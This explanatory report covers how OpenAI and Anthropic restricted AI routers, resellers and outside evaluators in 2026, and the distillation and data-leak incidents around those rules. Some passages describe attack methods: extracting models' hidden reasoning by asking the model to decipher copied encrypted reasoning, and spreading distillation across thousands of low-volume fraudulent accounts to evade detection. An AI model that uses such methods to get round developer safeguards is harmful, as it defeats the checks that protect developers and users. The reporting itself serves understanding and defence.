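# AI developers' restrictions on resellers and third-party evaluators, and whether they are coordinated

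## Who stands between an AI developer and the people who use or test its models?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and control access to them. They mostly sell closed models, which means they keep the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) on their own or a cloud partner's servers and give outsiders only the model's answers. Many customers reach these models through an intermediary, such as a reseller, router or cloud platform, that passes on their requests. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, also need access.

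In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules for intermediaries within weeks of each other, while both were negotiating with evaluators over what an evaluation report may disclose. Competitors who change their rules at about the same time may have agreed to do so, or they may have faced the same problem and separately chosen the same solution. Antitrust lawyers call the similar behaviour parallel conduct, whatever its cause.

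### The routes to a closed model

People who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, have an account with the developer, and nobody stands between them. Programmers use the application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. The customer's software identifies itself with a secret string called an API key, and the developer charges by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word.

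Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock offer developers' models alongside their own computing services, and authorised resellers sell access with the developer's permission. Anthropic applies its usage policy (its rules on what people may do with its models) to customers who buy through cloud platforms and authorised resellers as well as to its direct customers, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

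Other businesses build a developer's model into their own products, such as the coding assistant Cursor, and the developer can later withdraw it. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceXAI acquired the tool, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the date. Cursor's chief executive said that five percent of its customers relied on OpenAI. Anthropic said it would keep supplying Claude.

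Routers and gateways give customers one connection to many developers' models. The best-known is OpenRouter, which the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) described as a single API for more than 400 models from over 80 providers. A provider is any company that runs a model and sells its output. A programmer can switch models by changing a name in the code. 一色 calculated from OpenRouter's public charts that weekly traffic rose from about 4.9 trillion tokens in early September 2025 to about 115 trillion a year later. The leading American developers may have received little of that growth. Eight of the ten most used models in the later week were Chinese, and the only one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in second place with 12.9 trillion tokens.

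The last group is unauthorised proxies, which pass requests to a model without the developer's permission, often for users in countries that the developer excludes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied some of them, which it called "shadow APIs": services that resell access on their own credentials, get round regional limits and don't disclose where they send requests. The team found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time of writing. The study left out OpenRouter because it discloses its routing. What an operator discloses is only an indirect test of whether a developer gave permission. Customers get much the same things from both kinds of service: a web address, a key and a list of model names.

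### One request through a router

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant reaches its model through a router. The assistant sends the programmer's request with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then streams the answer back and records the number of tokens for the bill. Both connections are encrypted, but the first ends at the router and the second begins there, so the prompt, the answer, the files that the assistant reads and any passwords they contain exist as plain text on the router's machines.

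The programmer therefore gets the answer, the name of the model and the token count from the router. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how misleading this information can be. They sent identical requests to the official API and to 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer did. Answers differed detectably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheaper services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was not random, and a difference in answers does not show which model ran, since caching or added instructions can also cause one.

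The router's operator can read every prompt and answer and decides what to keep. OpenRouter says it stores metadata, such as token counts, for every request. It keeps prompts and answers only if the customer opts in or its screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, though for some models OpenRouter or the provider may keep them to prevent abuse. It also sorts a small anonymous sample of prompts by topic.

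When a request passes through a router, the developer reads the prompt and produces the answer, but the account it deals with belongs to the router. OpenRouter's customers can attach a code for each of their own users, which OpenRouter combines into a scrambled identifier and sends to the developer. Requests without a code share one identifier for the customer's whole account. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), from the cloud company Vercel, explains that such codes let a developer that detects abuse act against one user without affecting the customer's other traffic. Without them, the developer has to choose between blocking many people and blocking nobody. The developer may also have no record to check later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request.

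These promises are hard to check from outside, as an experiment by the security firm Dragos illustrated. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and links between July and November 2026, then watched for anyone who used them. Some of the stolen credentials were used within hours. OpenRouter dropped three providers and said that nobody had breached its own systems. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which cites the security site BleepingComputer, named them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. However, Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified the three. All three named companies host models that others developed, so the episode is evidence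 about hosting firms further down the chain, not direct evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic handle data.

### Who tests from outside

Outside evaluators give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained. Some test what the model can do, such as whether it can hack a company. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the developer's safety procedures. How much they learn depends largely on how much access the developer gives them.

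A contracted evaluator works from its own offices, using access that the developer arranges. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and Transluce among the small organisations, mostly nonprofits, that do this work. Evaluators can get more access than customers do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each gave the other special API access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

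An embedded evaluator sends staff to work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on an OpenAI device that never left the building. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and wrote a 61-page report for the company, but agreed to publish only a broad summary.

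The third group is researchers who open an account and pay like any other customer. Wu and colleagues worked this way, and even their study of resellers needed accounts with the developers, because it compared the resellers' answers with the official ones. Such researchers see only what a customer sees. They don't have to show the developer their results in advance, but they are still bound by its terms. In 2024 a group of experts asked for legal and technical protection in an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* summarised their complaint that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibit research into a model's weaknesses, and that researchers have no formal way to appeal if the company suspends their accounts. Speakers at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop that October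 repeated the request, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

### How a developer shuts the door

Developers restrict resellers and evaluators mainly through published terms, because everyone who opens an account accepts them. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made each customer responsible for everything done under its account, including by its own users. Customers could not share login credentials, use the models' output to develop competing models, or sell API keys.

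Confidentiality clauses bind people who learn more than a customer would. The 2023 terms already covered any information, marked or not, that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. Evaluators can face a similar restriction. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How far such control should reach came into dispute in October 2026.

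Developers also check accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden step-by-step reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reported that more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 extraction requests over two days, and that OpenAI traced a related group of over 15,000 users. OpenAI responded by tightening checks at registration and monitoring linked accounts more closely.

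Under its 2023 terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer without going to court if the law required it, to prevent a security risk or other credible harm, or for repeated or material breaches of its policies. It promised to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer. A customer who objected had to attempt an informal settlement for 60 days before starting arbitration. In that time, a business that depended on the model might lose its own customers. Anthropic also reserves the right to take milder steps, from a warning to limits on the speed and volume of use.

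### Why resellers and evaluators raise the same question

Routers and safety evaluators are different kinds of business, but both can work only while a developer permits it, and the developer may want something else. Routers make money when customers switch freely between developers' models, which developers seldom want. Evaluators build their reputations partly by finding faults, and Reuters noted that the companies they examine are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

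Developers have reasons to be cautious about both groups even without ill will toward either. The anonymous user behind a router may be a criminal or a competitor distilling the model. An embedded evaluator could take trade secrets to its next client.

Refusal also affects resellers and evaluators differently. A reseller that one developer turns away can still sell other developers' models, but nobody can replace the findings of an evaluator that a developer shuts out, since no other company has that model. If several developers adopt the same restriction, the reseller runs out of alternatives too, whether or not the developers agreed on it.

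### Prior approval, dropped and revived

Until 25 October 2022, programmers building on OpenAI's models had to submit each application for review and wait for permission to launch it. The date comes from the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, preserved by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. On 9 November OpenAI also stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

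OpenAI kept its limits on passing access to others. Its *Enterprise agreement*, in a version from the spring of 2023, prohibited customers from selling or transferring API keys without the company's prior written consent. The business terms of 28 August 2023 repeated the ban without mentioning consent, and said customers could not "resell or lease access" to their accounts. Customers could, however, build the API into their own applications and offer these to the public. A router is not clearly a reseller or an application, because it keeps its API key private but sells little besides access.

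OpenAI addressed that gap in October 2026, when it announced that routers and gateways would need its advance approval but applications with their own function would not. Unlike the 2022 review, which covered what an application did, the new one covers who may give others access to the model.

The main events of 2026, by date:

- 1 to 28 July: OpenAI detects and shuts down the campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning.
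- 21 July to 11 August: METR and Redwood Research carry out their embedded pilot at OpenAI.
- 28 August: OpenAI announces that it will end Cursor's access to its models.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators who can publish key findings "without editorial control"; OpenAI endorses editorial independence days later.
- September: evaluators issue their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers sign.
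- 29 September: six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation.
- 30 September: OpenAI discloses the July campaign, having shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- 5 to 8 October: talks between developers and evaluators over control of publication shift, at least at Anthropic.
- October: CNBC reports that OpenAI has dismissed three employees, two of whom blame their contacts with evaluators; OpenAI disputes this.
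- 22 October: METR and Redwood publish the summary of their pilot.
- 24 October: Infobae reports OpenAI's new usage policies.
- 12 November: Anthropic's new limits on resale and proxies take effect, on the date that OpenAI had proposed for Cursor's cut-off.
- 20 November: OpenAI's new policies take effect.
- 23 November: BleepingComputer reports that OpenRouter has removed three providers.

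## What do the developers' rules require of resellers, routers and gateways?

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their usage policies in October 2026. Since 20 November, companies have needed OpenAI's approval before giving other people direct access to its models. Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November, sets out no approval procedure. It bans some ways of passing on access to Claude and excludes customers in certain countries, along with companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in those countries.

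### OpenAI's approval requirement

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models, to get the company's review and approval beforehand. OpenAI published this new rule on 21 October. An application does not need approval solely because it uses OpenAI's models to power its own features.

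The policy doesn't define direct access or name routers and gateways. OpenAI gave those as examples in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). One way to draw the line is by what the customer gets. A router's customer chooses the model, writes the whole prompt and receives the model's answer, much as OpenAI's own API customers do. When someone clicks a "summarise this lease" button in a property app, the app picks the model and writes most of the prompt. A general chat app whose only feature is conversation with GPT falls in between, and the policy's wording doesn't settle which side it is on.

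Because of the word "solely", if the property app began giving its customers keys to send their own requests to GPT, it would need approval for that service. The exemption also doesn't guarantee access to models. Cursor is a coding tool with features of its own, but OpenAI still announced that it would withdraw its models after SpaceXAI bought the company.

OpenAI's policy contains no criteria or deadline for the review. OpenAI does list what it considers when deciding whether to make an exception for a use it otherwise bans: the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may well consider the same things when a router applies, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

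Some intermediaries may already have the permission they need. OpenAI explained in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them, so a router with written permission to offer GPT has grounds to continue without a new application.

A router that buys GPT from a cloud platform is a harder case, since its contract is with the platform. Fu Sheng, the head of the software company Cheetah Mobile, launched a router called EasyRouter in May 2026. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argued that OpenAI could require EasyRouter to get its approval even if it obtained the models through Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. The wording of OpenAI's clause supports that view, because it covers any service offering access to OpenAI's models, whoever supplies them. Enforcing the clause would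 depend on what the platform's own contract requires of the router. Platforms do pass on OpenAI's rules in some form. The data company Databricks, for instance, reproduces OpenAI's previous *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation.

### What an approved intermediary must do

In its announcement, OpenAI required approved intermediaries to adopt safeguards consistent with its standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 relays a Jiemian report. EconoTimes gave much the same list. The policy omits these duties, so a router will presumably find the binding version in whatever agreement comes with its approval.

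The duty to maintain safeguards follows from how OpenAI protects its models. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI distinguishes protections built into the model from those provided by the systems and people around it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse them no matter who forwards them. Account checks, traffic monitoring and human investigation work less well when a router holds the account, so OpenAI wants the router to carry them out.

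Routers can attach a code for each user, which helps with this. 虎嗅网 wrote that customers can supply these codes, which suggests that they are optional.

It is less clear what coordinating enforcement involves. 虎嗅网 took it to mean that a user banned from one router could not use another. EconoTimes reported that providers must align enforcement "across their services", which might only mean that each provider applies the same standard to all its own products. A ban across routers would be difficult with scrambled codes, since two routers would probably generate different codes for the same person. The routers would have to share names, payment details or some other common identifier.

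### Training other models on OpenAI's outputs

The same update expanded OpenAI's ban on using its models to build rivals. Earlier business terms prohibited customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing models. OpenAI now bans using its models or their outputs to "generate, prepare, select, or supply" training material for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own.

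The longer wording covers ways of helping to train a model without supplying text for it to imitate. For example, a company could have GPT score 10,000 answers written by the company's own model, then train that model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The new policy expressly covers scores, rankings and corrections, as well as writing training tasks, building the simulated environments in which models practise, and filtering other people's data.

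The ban extends to anyone who prepares training material for another party, even if they don't train the resulting model. It also covers a company that collects outputs for an ordinary purpose and later supplies them for training. A router that kept its customers' GPT answers and sold them to a rival developer for training would therefore break the rule.

Customers may still use the models for research, software development, benchmarking and product development within these limits. OpenAI's services agreement also allows a "Permitted Exception" to the ban on competing models, and the new policy preserves it.

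A separate clause prohibits attempts to extract protected reasoning, which the July campaign targeted. Infobae reported that its operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decipher it in another, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

### Anthropic's ban on unauthorised resale

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from reselling, proxying or otherwise providing access to Claude "through unauthorized means". Its two examples are services that send requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent "the product or client being used".

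A consumer subscription costs a fixed amount each month, so someone who buys one and lets many people use it can undercut the API price.

Anthropic's ban on misrepresenting the "product or client" seems to use "client" in the software sense, meaning the program that sends a request. A proxy might, for example, make its requests look as if they came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* reported the ban as covering false information about the product or its end users. A client can also be a customer, but the software meaning fits better in a clause about routing requests. If that reading is right, a router doesn't break this clause merely by not telling Anthropic who its users are.

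Anthropic doesn't define "unauthorized" in the policy. It mentions "authorized resellers", so permission to resell exists, but it doesn't explain how to get it. It also doesn't say whether a router needs special permission if it pays for an ordinary API account, uses no subscriptions and describes its service honestly. Under OpenAI's wording, such a router clearly has to apply.

Other clauses in the same part of the policy affect intermediaries. Customers may not give access to a person or organisation that Anthropic has banned, and they may not avoid paying, for example by using stolen payment details. They also need Anthropic's authorisation to train an AI model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI bans such training only when someone intends the new model as a substitute for OpenAI's, a condition that Anthropic's rule doesn't include.

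### Where a customer is and who owns it

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country, and on 4 September 2025 it announced that it was also excluding some companies in permitted countries because of their owners, citing legal and security risks. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations whose ownership puts them under control from places such as China, wherever they operate, including those more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* noted that the rule covered subsidiaries, and cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

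According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the 2026 version covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

Ownership can be hard to calculate through several layers. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a router in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the router, less than a majority. But the Beijing company controls the router through the holding company, so the control test would probably still exclude the router.

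Anthropic prohibits giving others, including end users, access that breaks its regional policy, so a router has to apply the policy to its customers as well as itself. Checking internet addresses might identify a user in Shanghai, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer in Dublin belongs to a Shanghai company. The router would have to ask its business customers who owns them.

### Which parts are new

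In its summary of the changes, OpenAI wrote that it had "clarified" its existing limits on training and its protections for young people, and that it had incorporated existing national security principles. It listed the approval requirement for intermediaries without calling it a clarification or an existing principle, which suggests that OpenAI regards it as an addition.

OpenAI's 2025 services agreement kept an existing ban on selling API keys, so businesses that sold them were already breaking the earlier terms. The change in the agreement matters more to routers, which keep their keys private.

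EconoTimes reported that Anthropic described its regional update as a clarification of existing policy. The 2025 announcement largely supports this, since it already contained the majority test and referred to control. But the newer version reportedly also counts stakes that individuals own, whereas the earlier majority test referred to companies.

Anthropic added the bans on resale through proxies and on evading payment, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*. It had already begun to restrict outside use of consumer accounts. *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026), from the minor news site The AI Report, described a change to the consumer terms on 18 February 2026 concerning how people log in to Claude through outside software such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

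An addition to a policy doesn't prove that the company used to allow the practice. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* made this point about a clause on planting misleading sources for search engines, when it compared the new text with the version that took effect on 15 September 2025. The same caution applies to resale.

Anthropic's penalties also changed slightly. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated comparison, gives the previous wording as "throttle, suspend, or terminate", so the warnings and limits are new. Anthropic can use any of these penalties when it suspects a violation, and the policy doesn't require a warning first.

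The main provisions compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 21 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| In force | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Routing or reselling access | Requires prior review and approval | Bans access "through unauthorized means", including through consumer subscriptions |
| Apps with their own features | Exempt from approval, but other rules apply | No separate approval rule; the policy also covers the app's end users |
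| Keys and accounts | Services agreement bans buying, selling or transferring API keys | Consumer terms ban sharing logins or keys |
| Location and ownership | No ownership test in the usage policies | Excludes entities based in, majority-owned from or controlled from unsupported regions |
| Misuse by an intermediary's users | Approved partners must maintain safeguards, investigate and coordinate enforcement | Customers may not give access to anyone whom Anthropic has banned |
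| Training on outputs | Banned for models intended as alternatives or substitutes | Banned for any AI model without authorisation |
| Penalties | OpenAI may withhold access; customers can appeal | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |

### Four cases

The four businesses below are invented, but each resembles services that already exist.

A company in Ireland runs a router that offers 50 developers' models through one API. It buys access at the official price and charges customers a 5 percent fee. Under OpenAI's rules, it must get approval before offering GPT, unless an existing agreement permits it. It must then maintain safeguards and investigate suspected misuse, so it needs to keep enough information to trace a request to a customer. Under Anthropic's rules, it must ensure its access is authorised, most safely through a reseller agreement. It must also keep out customers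 whom Anthropic has banned or whose location or ownership excludes them.

Routers differ in how easily they could meet these conditions. 虎嗅网 considered OpenRouter the best placed to win OpenAI's approval. OpenRouter charges the developers' own prices plus a 5.5 percent fee when customers add credit. 虎嗅网 expected more trouble for b.ai, a router that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It had over two million users by July, and people can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Without a way to identify users who break the rules, b.ai could not investigate them properly or keep them from returning.

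**A company's internal gateway.** A manufacturer sends its 3,000 employees' AI requests through one piece of software, which holds the company's API keys, limits spending by department and records what people ask. Employees using their employer's account aren't third parties in the ordinary sense, so the manufacturer probably doesn't need OpenAI's approval, though it might if it opened the gateway to suppliers or customers. Anthropic's rules also appear to allow this, unless the manufacturer is in an excluded group. They don't allow it to save money by sending the requests through a few personal Claude subscriptions.

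Many companies buy gateway software instead of building it. Cloudflare's *OpenAI* documentation describes a gateway that requires the customer's own OpenAI key. Fastly's *Route, control, and monitor AI model traffic* (2026) describes a similar service, where the customer supplies its provider credentials and issues substitute keys to its own applications. Neither service gives customers access they lacked, so there is a good argument that the vendors aren't the kind of intermediary OpenAI wants to review. But OpenAI's announcement mentioned AI gateways without distinguishing those that sell access from those that manage a customer's existing access.

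Fastly's service can log full requests and responses, and these records can also cause problems. If the manufacturer used Claude's logged answers to train a small program that sorts customer emails, it would need Anthropic's authorisation. Training the same program on GPT's answers would probably comply with OpenAI's policy, because an email sorter isn't a substitute for GPT.

A tutoring app that chooses the model, adds instructions about the curriculum and shows 14-year-olds algebra hints fits OpenAI's exemption well and needs no approval as an intermediary. It still has to follow the rest of the policy, which bans academic dishonesty and exposing minors to inappropriate material. OpenAI also requires human review for automated decisions that materially affect a person's education.

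Anthropic would require the app to tell pupils that they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface, and to follow its additional guidelines for products serving minors. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk, pointed out that a business with a public chatbot may face consequences for its users' behaviour. The tutoring company would therefore need terms that let it suspend a pupil who misuses the app, since Anthropic could otherwise act against the company's own account. If the company began selling schools a general-purpose key to the underlying model, it would be a router for that part of its business.

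Someone might buy 20 ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, connect them to a proxy and sell access to 300 people for far less than the official price. This would break OpenAI's new rule against providing direct access without approval. It would also match an example in Anthropic's policy almost exactly. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit subscribers from sharing their logins or making their accounts available to anyone else.

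The business model leaves little room for compliance. 虎嗅网 reported that sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu draw on pools of accounts, some of them stolen or leaked, and sell access for 5 to 30 percent of the official price. One seller advertised unlimited use for 44.9 yuan a month. Buyers have little protection if the developer closes the accounts, and the service itself may be malicious. *Your Agent Is Mine*, an experiment cited in the article, tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 tried to use cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

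OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow subscribers to connect their ChatGPT accounts to outside software through a feature called Sign in with ChatGPT. Each person connects their own account, unlike an arrangement in which 300 people use 20 accounts that belong to someone else. The outside service receives identifying information such as a name or email address.

### Approvals and enforcement since November

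Little public information exists about how OpenAI is applying the approval rule. Its usage policies do not list approved or refused intermediaries. OpenAI updated its service terms on 13 November, a week before the rule took effect, without adding a clause about resellers. Anthropic's policy mentions authorised resellers but does not name any.

A router that still offers GPT hasn't necessarily obtained approval. It may have an older agreement, be waiting for a decision, buy through a cloud platform or be ignoring the rule. A router that stops offering GPT may have been refused approval, or may have chosen to drop it because the duties cost too much. Only a statement by OpenAI or the router would settle which explanation is correct.

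OpenRouter's removal of three providers in November, after the Dragos experiment, wasn't an instance of OpenAI enforcing its policy either.

虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and risk, and to act consistently and proportionately. OpenAI also said it would reconsider a restriction if the customer's behaviour, commitments or safeguards changed enough to resolve the original concern, but gave no details of the procedure. Its policy lets customers appeal if they think the company has made a mistake, but does not guarantee that a router can keep serving GPT during the appeal.

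## Are intermediaries restricted to prevent misuse or to hold off competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic present their rules for intermediaries as protection against misuse. They also have a commercial reason to dislike routers, which let customers switch to another developer's model by changing the model name in their code. Both motives can be real at once. For example, a company that uses GPT's answers to train a substitute for GPT, a practice called distillation, breaks OpenAI's rules and may also take OpenAI's customers.

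### Distillation through resold accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for what it calls national security reasons. In February 2026 the company reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that Chinese developers buy access anyway from commercial proxies, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, described one network that operated more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones from ordinary customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. When a developer closes one of these accounts, the proxy opens another.

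The campaigns in that report came from three Chinese companies. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to train a model on the grades, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, focused on reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, many of them about coding. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

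US government agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, summarised in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. They said the companies had used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators and grey-market proxies. The advisory is useful because the agencies don't sell AI models, though they may have relied partly on what the developers told them.

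In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts during one ten-day period. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covered this report alongside OpenAI's account of the July campaign, which also involved Moonshot. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 56 requests each, or fewer than six a day. A busy programmer could easily send more than that in an hour, so no single account would have stood out.

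The July campaign against OpenAI was spread even more thinly, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 accounts, or about four per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* confirmed that the operators had found ways to expose the models' hidden reasoning without breaking into the company's databases.

OpenAI didn't say how often the attempts succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the accounts had links to Moonshot. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it didn't know whether everyone involved was working together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution and, when asked, declined to share more for security reasons. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi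 K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

The evidence for the weakness is stronger than the evidence about who exploited it. Independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and found that hidden reasoning could leak from all three companies' systems. They told the developers, who acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks.

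OpenAI treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI argued that someone could use the extracted reasoning to train a model that lacks the original's safeguards. For example, GPT might refuse to help a stranger break into a hospital's network, but a model trained on GPT's reasoning about computer security could learn the skills without learning to refuse.

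Intermediaries make this kind of campaign harder to stop. When 4,000 accounts send four requests each, the developer has to notice that the accounts belong together, perhaps from shared payment details or internet addresses. If the same people buy through a router that doesn't pass on a code for each user, the developer sees only one large customer.

Some of the July activity passed through intermediaries. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose requests went through their services, but didn't say what share of the activity this was. The evidence from earlier campaigns is more direct. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions through disguised third-party routers. Computer Weekly quoted OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies also rely on "networks of unauthorised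 resellers".

### The leaks that Dragos found

Intermediaries can also expose the people who use them, as Dragos found when it planted fake credentials and links in nearly two million prompts. Each one appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt or a copy. Some of the credentials were keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, where Dragos could watch what thieves did without risking real data.

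*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) says that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred Amazon keys.

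Other leaks didn't require a break-in. Cybernews reported that resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Some US-based providers passed prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one of the planted links turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Some providers appeared to ignore customers' instructions not to store their data.

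Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the connections it offered. Dragos had flagged some of these connections, and OpenRouter withdrew the label from others as a precaution. It also began adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

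OpenRouter linked to incident notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI, and warned that other affected providers had not published one. By 1 December it still hadn't confirmed which three companies it had removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The Colombian technology site ENTER.CO summarised the three notices:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
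- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server handling requests that came through OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and might have kept access until 8 November.
- Novita said that it had mistakenly sent some customers' requests to MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed the model they were using, between 28 May and 11 November.

The Dragos test is good evidence that intermediaries and hosting companies can be careless with data, but it is weaker support for the developers' rules. The three notices concern models from the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Approval from OpenAI wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents, because none of them involved GPT. OpenAI also announced its rule on 21 October, four weeks before Dragos published its findings, so they are unlikely to have prompted it.

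OpenAI now asks approved intermediaries to investigate violations, and the test is relevant to whether a router can do that. OpenRouter seems to have learned about these violations from outside researchers, though it acted quickly once it knew.

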